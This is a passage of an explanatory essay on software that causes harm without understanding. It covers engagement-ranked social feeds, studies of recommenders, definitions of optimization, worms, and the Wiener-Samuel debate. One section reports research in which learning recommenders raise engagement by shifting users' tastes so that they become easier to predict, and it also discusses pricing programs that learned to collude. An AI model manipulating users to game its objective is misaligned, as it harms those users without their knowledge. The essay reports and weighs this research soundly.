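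The company's tests are better evidence because the company changed the ranking and observed the result. Part of the 2018 formula boosted posts that were likely to keep getting shares or comments as they spread from user to user. In early tests, false content spread less when the company reduced this boost for posts about health and civic issues. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that when Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and were no less active.

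Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the 2018 change would strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being. According to internal documents, the company was also worried that users were commenting and posting less. Neither aim required an angrier platform, so if the early effects were large enough to count, they are a fair counterexample to the unintended-harm version of the grounding requirement.

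The later effects are a weaker counterexample, because Facebook knew about the problem. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on it, proposed removing the boost for reshared posts more widely. She wrote afterward that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but the company would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with the interaction measure. From then on, managers had considered some of the harm and were willing to accept it as a side effect.

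### Whether feeds learn to change their users

The formula also leaves out the user's own tastes. A program scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making users easier to predict. Some researchers worry that feeds will learn to make users easier to predict. Nobody would have programmed that strategy, just as nobody programmed the high prices in the collusion experiments.

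In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when this might happen. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average 0, so the best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. A program that learned in the ordinary way, by correcting itself after each guess, almost never exploited this.

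The researchers then trained many copies of the program side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best. A copy that happened to make the bad guess did better afterward, so it was more likely to survive. With many copies, the bad guess often spread through the whole group, although the researchers had not changed what counted as success.

Giving future rewards no weight did not reliably prevent the problem. In a second test, a Q-learning program with this setting (*γ* = 0) should have learned to take the action with the higher reward in the current round. In three of five runs, it instead chose the other action 80 to 90 percent of the time, giving up some reward now for more in the next round. The program usually repeated its previous action, so when it chose the one with the lower immediate reward, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having chosen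 it last time. Its table of estimated rewards attributed that benefit to the current choice.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which recommending an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much they liked what they saw. Compared with ordinary training, training with competing copies produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. Among equally accurate programs, the change was larger only for those that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly. The simulation shows that a new training method can strengthen such changes if they exist, but not whether real readers change in this way, because the researchers built the changes into it.

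In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared simulated recommenders, including one that maximized immediate engagement and another that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, to maximize engagement over time. The simulation represented each user's taste as an angle on a circle, and users with tastes in certain regions of the circle made more predictable choices.

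The researchers scored what users ended up choosing by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| What the recommender maximized | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement over time | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
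| Engagement over time, plus the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximized engagement over time achieved the highest engagement by shifting users' tastes toward a region where they were easy to satisfy. What users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Adding the other two scores to the objective prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat.

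Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setup in which the recommender would gain from changing its users, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. Some of the conditions for it exist at real companies. YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies also test versions of a ranking against each other to find which ones keep users coming back. This resembles the way Krueger and colleagues kept the best copies, and it could favor versions that change users even if no single version looks ahead. That is a good reason to look for the effect in real feeds, but so far the evidence for it comes from simulations.

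### What a real feed puts in front of people

Milli and colleagues have some of the best evidence about the content of a real feed. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users let a browser extension record the first ten posts that the ranking chose for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the participants about every post.

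The posts the ranking chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17 SD. The difference in anger was largest among political posts, at 0.75 SD. These differences are moderate, closer to the weak correlation in the example above than to Russell's extreme values.

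Participants also said whether they wanted to see posts like these. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking increased use while selecting political posts that people said they wanted less.

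Ranking posts by what users say they want may not solve this. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by participants' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because the reordering removed attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, though, and a platform could draw on many more.

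The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, and they got similar results when they used the language model GPT-4 to judge the posts. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured how people felt immediately after reading each post, so it can't show whether the feelings lasted.

### Whether feeds change political attitudes

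The largest experiments on lasting effects found almost none. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The chronological feed changed how much political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. In a related experiment, they removed reshared posts from people's feeds and again detected no change in beliefs or opinions.

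Ranking may still have effects that this experiment missed. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporary measures against misinformation in place during part of the experiment, so the ordinary feed may have shown less misinformation than usual. Milli and colleagues note that moving some users to another feed doesn't undo ranking's effect on what everyone else posts. If politicians have already learned to write angrier posts, people with a chronological feed will see those posts too.

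*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found another possible reason. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so they could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

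Turning the ranked feed on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one. Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on opinions, which agrees with the Meta experiment.

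Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed people more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and would still follow them and see their posts in a chronological feed if they later turned the ranking off. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched.

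This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. That group had only about 1,200 participants, so the estimates for turning the ranking on are less precise than those for turning it off.

Whether the result counts as harm is also debatable. A more conservative opinion is no more harmful than a more liberal one, and neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility toward the other party. Any harm would have to be that a company's ranking changed people's opinions without their knowing it. Maximizing engagement may not have caused the shift, because the researchers warn that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. However, they cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking favored right-wing content before Elon Musk bought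 the company.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or contempt for democracy down for some participants and up for others. Feelings toward the other party became about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale when these posts were moved down, and about 2 points colder when they were moved up. The researchers compared this to about three years of the long-term change in the United States.

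Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. It is weaker evidence about X's own ranking, because the researchers chose which posts to move and how far. Milli and colleagues' audit found that Twitter's ranking showed people more hostile posts, so the two studies together suggest how a feed could increase hostility. But when Gauthier and colleagues turned on the real ranking for seven weeks, they found no increase in hostility between the parties. The ranking as a whole may have a smaller effect than a change aimed at hostile posts, or X users may already have been so used to such posts that seven more weeks made little difference.

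### Whether YouTube leads people to extreme videos

The best audits give little support to critics' frequent claim that YouTube leads viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones because more extreme videos keep them watching.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Only a small share of them watched much far-right content, and many of those who did reached it from other websites. Viewers did not generally move toward more extreme videos during a session, though they would have if the recommendations were drawing them in.

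Browsing records can't show what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to estimate this with automated accounts. Several accounts first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would recommend videos to them as it would to that user. One account then continued with the user's choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the user had chosen, especially when that user had watched a lot of partisan content.

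So for most people in these studies, their own choices explain their viewing better than the recommendations do. The results do not rule out harm to a small group, which an average could hide. YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content, so the later experiment is weak evidence about the system that critics first criticized. Even so, Brookings' charge that YouTube's recommender promoted misinformation needs more careful evidence than the popular story about viewers falling down a rabbit hole.

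### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. If Facebook's ranking was responsible for even a small part of this, it caused worse harm than Knight's trading program or any of the worms.

In 2018, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred in Myanmar, where most users treated Facebook as the whole internet. It described the company's response as "slow and ineffective." But the mission did not try to measure how much Facebook's ranking of posts had contributed to the spread of hatred. It called for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech in the country.

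Amnesty International concluded in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Meta's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had contributed substantially to the atrocities against them. Its evidence included internal documents, among them a 2019 memo in which employees said that recommendations and the pursuit of engagement were a significant reason hate speech flourished on Facebook. The memo was about the platform worldwide. It makes Amnesty's account of Myanmar more believable, but it doesn't show how many people saw a hateful post in 2017 because of the ranking, or what they did afterward.

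Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. In its reply to Amnesty, Meta said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable, and that advice from the UN mission and local groups guided its safety work there. The 2018 concession is different from accepting that the company's software spread hate speech, because Facebook could also have removed too little of it with a chronological feed.

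The formula in the opening example cannot have caused the violence of 2017, because Facebook introduced it in January 2018. Facebook's earlier ranking also favored posts that people were likely to react to, so Amnesty's argument doesn't depend on the 2018 formula. But people wrote the posts and soldiers carried out the attacks, and nobody has been able to estimate how much less violence there would have been if Facebook had shown the same posts in chronological order.

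### Addictive design in court

The newest accusations are about how long feeds hold people's attention, whatever the posts contain. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before, but that lawsuit was mostly about protecting children from sexual exploitation, so it has less to do with feeds.

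The judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*) and denied the companies a new trial (Sunil, June 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta then appealed (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*).

A jury can hear evidence about one person's life in more detail than any survey, but its verdict doesn't show how often such harm occurs. The lawsuit was also about the apps' whole design, including autoplaying videos and endless pages, which would keep people scrolling even if posts appeared in chronological order. Gauthier and colleagues tested the ranking by itself and found that turning it on or off had no significant effect on well-being. However, their participants were adults who used X for seven weeks, so the result is weak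 evidence about children who have used Instagram or YouTube for years.

In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It pointed to endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes any final decision. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their designs create, so the Commission can rule against a company without showing that its feed injured a particular person, which the plaintiff in Los Angeles had to show.

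## Do these systems optimize anything, and do they understand nothing?

A program that does great harm while understanding nothing refutes the harm version of the grounding requirement, whether or not it optimizes anything. But Bostrom's argument is about machines that steer the world toward the wrong outcome, and a program that just breaks down is poor evidence about those. The cases are therefore relevant to his argument only if the programs optimized something, and they count against the critics only if the programs understood nothing. Fewer cases meet both conditions than people who cite them tend to assume.

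Researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. According to *Defining optimization*, people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Two informal definitions are clear enough to apply here, though they sometimes give different results.

### Recovery, selection and control

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed the first account in *The ground of optimization*. He calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points (its basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

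One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly shifts the guess in whichever direction makes (*x*² − 2)² smaller. With Flint's settings, each step is

*x* ← *x* − 0.004*x*(*x*² − 2).

A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, then about 1.008, and rises slowly to 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, it comes back down to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were changed like this.

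Flint notes that every basin has an edge, but this basin is smaller than his essay suggests. He counts every number the computer can store as a good starting point, yet a start of −1 leads to −1.414, and a start of 30 makes the guess diverge.

Billiard balls fail Flint's test because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, since it stays in its new orbit after a push. A ball in a valley passes weakly, because it rolls back to the bottom after a shove unless a barrier across the slope stops it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system pass much more strongly, so optimization in this sense is a matter of degree.

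Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimization" for two different activities. Selection means trying many options, scoring each one and keeping the best. Control means making a single attempt and correcting it along the way. A heat-seeking missile gets only one flight, so it uses its sensors to correct its course. A thermostat is a very simple controller. A chess program does both, because it has only one game to play but compares many moves before choosing each one. Demski offers no precise definition and says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

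Here is how the main cases do.

| System | Target | Feedback | Search | Recovery from disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer outbreak | Every vulnerable machine infected, though no copy stores this goal | None | Random scanning, with no comparison of results | Strong against restarts, none against patches |
| Knight's Power Peg in 2012 | None | Broken | None | None |
| Mutual fund's selling program in 2010 | 75,000 contracts sold | Trading volume over the last minute | None | Finished the sale despite the crash |
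| Pricing programs | High long-run profit | Profit in each round | Random trials while learning | Prices usually back within five to seven rounds |
| Engagement-ranked feed | High weighted sum of predicted reactions | Users' recorded reactions | Scores many posts and keeps the highest | Plausible, but with little public evidence |

### The worm and the broken counter

Slammer's outbreak passes Flint's test, although no copy of the worm measured anything. The outbreak could have started from almost any infected computer and still headed toward infecting nearly every vulnerable machine. It could also recover, because restarting a computer cleared the worm from its memory but left the flaw in place. If administrators had restarted half of the infected machines at once, late in the outbreak, the infected share in the logistic model would have climbed from 50 percent back to 90 percent in ln(9)/*K*,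 or about 27 seconds.

If they had instead kept restarting infected machines at a steady rate *μ*, the equation would become

*da/dt* = *Ka*(1 − *a*) − *μa*,

and the infected share would settle at 1 − *μ*/*K*. Restarting each infected machine once a minute, on average, would still leave about 80 percent of them infected at any time. Restarts alone would end the outbreak only if each machine got one about every 12 seconds. (Congestion would make the real figures less extreme.)

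A network can head for a target even when nothing in it aims there. Flint gives the example of a tree, which grows toward its full size and grows back after someone cuts off its branches, but has no separate part that optimizes the rest. An outbreak is similar, since every infected machine is both a result of the spread and a source of it.

However, this test is easy to pass. A forest fire or a flu epidemic would pass for the same reasons, and nobody considers a fire intelligent. By Demski's account, Slammer did hardly any optimization, because its copies never compared one address with another and had no sensor to guide them. The Morris worm did a little more, since it checked each computer for an existing copy.

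Knight's program, Power Peg, fails both tests. With a working counter, it had been a controller, much like a thermostat. If an order for 100 shares bought only 60, the counter would show the shortfall and the program would keep buying. After Knight moved the counter, the program no longer had a target. Flint observes that a system with a separate optimizing part can often cope with disturbances to everything except that part, and Power Peg fits this description.

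Power Peg was not aiming for an ever larger position, even though its position kept growing. Flint does allow targets with no upper limit, such as getting rich, but a person who wants to be rich and loses some money will try to win it back. If Knight's traders had sold a million of the unwanted shares by hand, Power Peg would not have bought any faster to replace them, and the final position would have been a million shares smaller. MIRI's remark that the programs were "merely efficient at what they did" is therefore too generous. "Malfunction" is the better word, because the programs were fast but no longer aimed at anything.

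The mutual fund's selling program in the flash crash did work as a controller, using the market's volume as feedback, but it did not control the price. Nothing in it steered prices toward a crash or pushed them back down when they recovered.

### Prices and posts

The pricing programs that learned to collude are the clearest case of optimization among these systems. While learning, they tried prices and kept an estimate of what each was worth, which looks like selection. In a live market it would also be control, because a firm would lose real money on each bad trial. *Selection vs Control* makes this point about the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must learn which slot machine has the best payout while paying for every pull.

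The replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso comes close to measuring Flint's basin directly, since about nine in ten of its pairs of programs reached the same outcome from every possible starting point. That outcome was neither program's objective, because each was rewarded only for its own profit. The basin also had limits, since changing a trained program's partner was enough to push it out.

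Feeds fit Demski's account more clearly than Flint's. Ranking posts is plainly selection in Demski's sense. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post about X's published code, describes a system that gathers a few thousand candidate posts for a user, keeps the best 50 and displays 35. Flint does not count a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass as an optimizer, and a program that scores a list once and sorts it is not very different.

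The larger loop might pass this test. In that loop, users react to posts, the company records their reactions and the next predictions change. If a user loses interest in football, the feed should drift toward whatever she now responds to. This is fairly likely, since X's ranking model takes each user's recent behavior as an input. But the evidence is much less direct than a forced price cut followed by a measured recovery.

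A feed can fairly be said to optimize a stated objective, as long as the statement includes more than the weighted sum. According to the same blog post, X's code cuts the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5 percent and a third to 43.75 percent, down to a floor of 25 percent. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, then reshuffles the top of the list for variety. X confirms that it adjusts scores for repeated authors and for accounts the user doesn't follow, but doesn't give the numbers. Under these rules, an author's second post can rank below a post whose original score was only two-thirds as high. Engineers presumably added such corrections because they disliked what the plain sum produced, which suggests that the objective partly reflects problems they saw in earlier results.

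### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the second half of the counterexample its best-known name, competence without comprehension. His *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) traces the idea to Darwin and the mathematician Alan Turing. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job, and many who did it had degrees in mathematics. Turing saw that they didn't need to know what arithmetic was, because a person or machine that follows the right rule for each symbol will get the right answer.

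Dennett finds the same thing in nature. A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more of the food. That is a good reason to push them out, but the chick does not need to know it. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales" because they explain why a behavior exists even though nobody thought of them.

A natural objection is that the competence of these systems belongs to whoever or whatever made them. According to a paper on learned optimization quoted in *Selection vs Control*, a bottle cap does not optimize anything, but bottle caps "have been optimized to keep water in place." Searle similarly holds that when someone uses a pocket calculator, the only real addition takes place in that person's mind.

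The objection covers two different situations, and another of Dennett's examples shows the difference. A lobster trap and the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds in a stream have very similar features, for similar reasons. The people who make lobster traps know most of those reasons and can write them down in a patent application. The reasons for the sieve's features are not written down anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process of natural selection.

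Slammer resembles the lobster trap because its designer presumably knew why a worm that waits for no reply would spread quickly, so the understanding can be credited to a person rather than the program. The learned pricing strategies are closer to the sieve. People chose the reward and the list of prices, but nobody worked out how one program should respond when the other cut its price. The credit would have to go to the learning rule, which has no more insight into markets than natural selection has into streams. Tracing a competence to training or evolution explains where it came from but does not identify anyone who understood it.

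Dennett is hard to cite in support of the claim that these programs understood nothing at all. He lists Searle among the "mind creationists," who deny that minds could have arisen by gradual steps from mindless parts. If understanding does build up gradually, simple systems may already have some of it. As a machine's competence grows, Dennett writes, the claim that it has no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive." In remarks published by Big Think, he describes comprehension as an effect of many competences, not an independent source of them. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how much each program understood than whether it understood anything.

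### The least that could count as understanding

A very modest standard for understanding would require a program to have an internal state that varies with a fact about the world, that helps determine what the program does, and that can be wrong. A thermostat meets this standard, since a faulty thermometer will make it heat a room that is already warm. Searle or Jaeger would call the standard far too easy to meet, but it is useful here because a program that fails it understands nothing by almost anyone's standard.

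Slammer fails this test. Its 376 bytes of code used only one fact to choose where to send copies, the time since the computer had started, and any other varying number would have worked as well. The worm held no information about its targets, so no part of it could be wrong about them.

Power Peg with a working counter would have met the standard, because the counter tracked a real fact about the customer's order. By 2012 it no longer did, and this made Knight's program dangerous. That gives the critics some support, since the program would have stopped if it had still tracked that one fact.

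A pricing program's table of numbers also meets the standard, within a tiny domain, because experience can show that its profit estimates are wrong. But nothing in the table stands for a price or a rival, and Searle would add that the numbers are about profit only because people read them that way. Even someone who disagrees with him would struggle to find grounded understanding in such a table.

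### Whether feeds have begun to read posts

Feeds are the hardest case because they are changing. A program that predicts whether a person will share a post holds a lot of information about people's behavior, but for a long time it could make that prediction with little information about what the post said. If a language model now processes each post first, it is much harder to defend the claim that feeds understand nothing.

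X's owner, Elon Musk, promised such a change in October 2025. Social Media Today quoted him as writing, "Grok will literally read every post and watch every video." Grok is the language model made by his company xAI. After X published its new code the following January, a researcher told Engadget that a post's score depends on Grok's estimate of how likely a user is to like or share it.

According to X, the published program that ranks posts in its feed uses the architecture of Grok-1, an earlier version of Grok, but takes in embeddings instead of text. These embeddings are lists of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent the user, the posts, their authors and the user's past actions. X's description of these inputs does not mention the words of any post.

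According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, the code finds a post's embedding by multiplying the post's ID number by a constant, adding another constant and taking the remainder after division by a large prime. It then converts the result into a row number in a table. With small invented numbers, post 12 gives (5 × 12 + 3) mod 101 = 63. The program repeats this with different constants and adds up the rows it finds. The formula has the same form as the one Slammer used to generate addresses, and it doesn't depend on whether post 12 is about kittens or a war. The post's subject can affect the embedding only indirectly, through who reacted to the post and who wrote it.

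Another part of X's system does examine content. The company's May 2026 release included Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories and looks for spam and rule violations. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again*, a newsletter's account of the release, reports that Grox also classifies what is said in a video and what an image shows. So models that interpret posts help determine what X labels or removes, while the ranker, at least in the public code, still works mainly from IDs and past behavior. X has not published the full model it runs, so the two parts may be less separate in practice.

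LinkedIn tried using a language model to rank its feed, then abandoned the approach. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers wrote out everything about a post as text, asked the model whether the member would click, and used the strength of its "Yes" as the prediction. Each post took hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that such models process, and a member's history took tens of thousands. The model did well on posts from strangers but struggled with posts from a member's own contacts, because the engineers could not easily describe the strength of a relationship in words. It never beat the existing ranker with real users. LinkedIn instead built a system that represents each post in a member's history with two tokens, one for the post and one for what the member did.

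Language models have had more success at an earlier stage, when a feed picks which of an enormous number of posts to rank. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how to train one on members' reactions so that it can find suitable posts at the scale of LinkedIn's feed. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) adds a language model that changes a feed in response to users' requests. Working systems usually store posts as scrambled IDs or lists of numbers, so the designers had to build a component that translates these into ordinary descriptions the language model could use.

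Meta makes the largest claims. In its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) told investors that its apps would no longer rely only on "statistical patterns of what types of people engage with what content." In the second-quarter call, it described language models that add "a first-principles understanding of what the content is about." This contrast fits the engineering papers, though a company talking to investors has reasons to make its old product sound crude and its new one clever. Feeds in 2026 are partway through a change, with language models reading posts at some stages while other programs predict reactions from behavior.

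The best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's 2018 formula and Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, both of which predate this change. Those systems rewarded behavior, though they took some account of content, since platforms have long used software to detect spam and banned material.

Harms from newer feeds built on language models still count against the grounding requirement for anyone who accepts Searle's Chinese room argument. That argument implies that a language model doesn't understand the posts it processes, however well it sorts them, so a feed built on one still understands nothing. A critic who says the language model does understand can reject the feed as a counterexample, but then has to admit that current AI already has the understanding it was supposed to lack.

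### Which counterexamples are clean

The Slammer worm is the clearest counterexample to the claim that software must understand something to cause harm. It did well-documented damage without meeting even the standard of understanding that a thermostat meets. It also drove a network toward a single outcome, but only by spreading, as a fire does.

The pricing programs optimized much better and understood almost as little, but the experiments that show this harmed no one. The German gas stations had real customers, but nobody outside the software companies knows how the stations' programs arrived at high prices. The older feeds combine a stated objective, strong selection and real users. Researchers have measured moderate harm from these feeds, and any terrible harm remains uncertain, which weakens them as counterexamples.

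Knight's loss and the flash crash are cases of harm without optimization. Power Peg no longer had a target, and the mutual fund's program met its target, but the damage was to something it did not control. Both cases show that software can cause large losses without understanding anything, but a machine that pursues the wrong goal well would be much more like the pricing programs.

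## Did people supply the understanding these systems lacked?

Slammer contained no information about the computers it attacked, but it could infect them only because someone had learned a great deal about SQL Server. Facts like this support a strong objection. The grounding requirement is about what a system can do by itself, and none of these programs acted by itself. People studied the software flaws, built the networks and read the posts. On this view, the cases show only that a tool can do harm without understanding anything.

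Searle's Chinese room already contains the objection. The man in the room gives good answers without knowing Chinese, presumably because the people who wrote his rules do know it. Searle concluded that a computer's symbols mean nothing by themselves, and that any meaning they appear to have is only in the minds of the programmers and users. Similarly, he argued that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools extend human purposes, and people naturally describe a tool as if those purposes were its own.

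Most of the harm in these cases would not have happened without some human understanding, but this does not show that anyone understood what harm would follow.

### The exploit that leaked in 2017

The history of EternalBlue, the main exploit in WannaCry and NotPetya, supports the objection well. It used flaws in a Windows file-sharing system that dated from 1983. According to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) spent nearly a year finding the flaws and writing the code. The agency had EternalBlue by 2012 and used it for at least five years in surveillance and counterterrorism. The exploit could give an outsider full control of any of about 400 million vulnerable computers without the owner clicking on anything.

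The Shadow Brokers stole the EternalBlue exploit along with other NSA tools. Early in 2017 the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14. When the group published the exploit on April 14, many computer owners still hadn't installed the fix. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers before WannaCry appeared on May 12. NotPetya followed on June 27.

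In February, security researchers had found an early version of WannaCry that had no way to spread. Three months later, with the NSA's EternalBlue exploit added, it spread worldwide. The other parts were much easier to obtain. Halstead and Righetti note that comparable programs for encrypting or wiping files now sell for about $1,000, and they consider exploits as powerful as EternalBlue the main bottleneck for worms of this kind. In the dataset they use, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms after 2009, and both came soon after EternalBlue leaked.

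They are less sure why the leak mattered so much. North Korea and Russia may have been unable to develop such exploits, or may have been saving the ones they had for espionage. Either way, the knowledge was scarce even among governments.

The worms' makers did not have to repeat the analysts' year of work or share their aims. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized the American government for "stockpiling" software flaws that it often could not keep secure, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). But the makers still needed skill. State hackers wrote both worms, and WannaCry was still full of errors. Another worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools but contained no destructive code, and its developer shut it down within weeks.

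### Networks that act on simple signals

Even a good exploit needs an environment where a short message can have large effects. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls building such an environment "enveloping." Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which summarizes his work, explains the idea with a dishwasher. The machine can clean dishes without washing them as a person does because people have built a closed box in which a much simpler process gives the same result.

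A stock exchange is an envelope of this kind. An order to buy 100 shares is only a few pieces of data, but the exchange automatically matches it with a seller, and its rules make the trade binding. Power Peg could therefore leave Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted shares without any concept of ownership or debt. The internet's designers likewise let almost any computer send a packet to any other, so Slammer could infect a vulnerable computer with a single packet.

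This agrees with Jaeger's view that algorithms work only in small worlds that people have prepared for them. The people who prepared these worlds understood packets and orders, but they had uses in mind other than worms and broken trading programs.

The part of the world prepared for software also keeps growing. Floridi (2013) described enveloping as a cumulative trend, with more devices, sensors and documents online every day. A program's inability to cope outside its envelope is less comforting if hospitals, shipping companies and emergency call centers are inside it.

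### Readers who understand the posts

With a feed, readers supply much of the understanding after the program has ranked the posts. X's published ranker works mainly from ID numbers and past behavior, but readers know what a post says, decide whether to believe it and may act on it. Searle's remark covers them because it includes the people who use a machine as well as those who program it.

Readers also keep supplying understanding while the system runs, because it uses each reaction to a post in its next ranking. A critic could fairly describe a feed as a crowd of people influencing one another through a sorting program.

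But nobody in the crowd needs to understand the selection as a whole. A reader can understand every post on the screen without knowing why it was chosen or what other people are seeing. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit understood the political posts well enough to prefer the chronological feed's selection, but this gave them little control over which political posts the ranking algorithm showed them.

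### Wiener's reply, and Samuel's answer

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the basic reply before Searle made his argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under their control. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand everything a machine does. But a machine can act much faster than people can work out what it is doing, so their understanding may come too late to prevent a disaster.

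Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximizes production. The owner knows what bottles are for and what bankruptcy means, but he could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because his body no longer senses its own position.

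Knight's loss in 2012 was very similar. Its staff had the understanding of trading that Power Peg lacked, but they did not know which code was responsible, and their attempted repair made the problem worse by starting Power Peg on seven more servers.

One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered him in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a passage in which he argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that a machine puts out only what people put in, except in "an infrequent case of malfunctioning."

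That exception is enough to sink the unintended-harm version of the grounding requirement. Knight's loss was an infrequent malfunction, and an enormously expensive one.

Samuel's subsidiary intentions don't help much with programs that learn, either, because they give people no warning of what a machine will do. The researchers in the pricing experiments told their programs to maximize profit, and the programs learned to answer a price cut with a cut of their own. Samuel could say that this response followed from the researchers' instruction, but nobody had chosen it, and the researchers had to run experiments to find out what it was.

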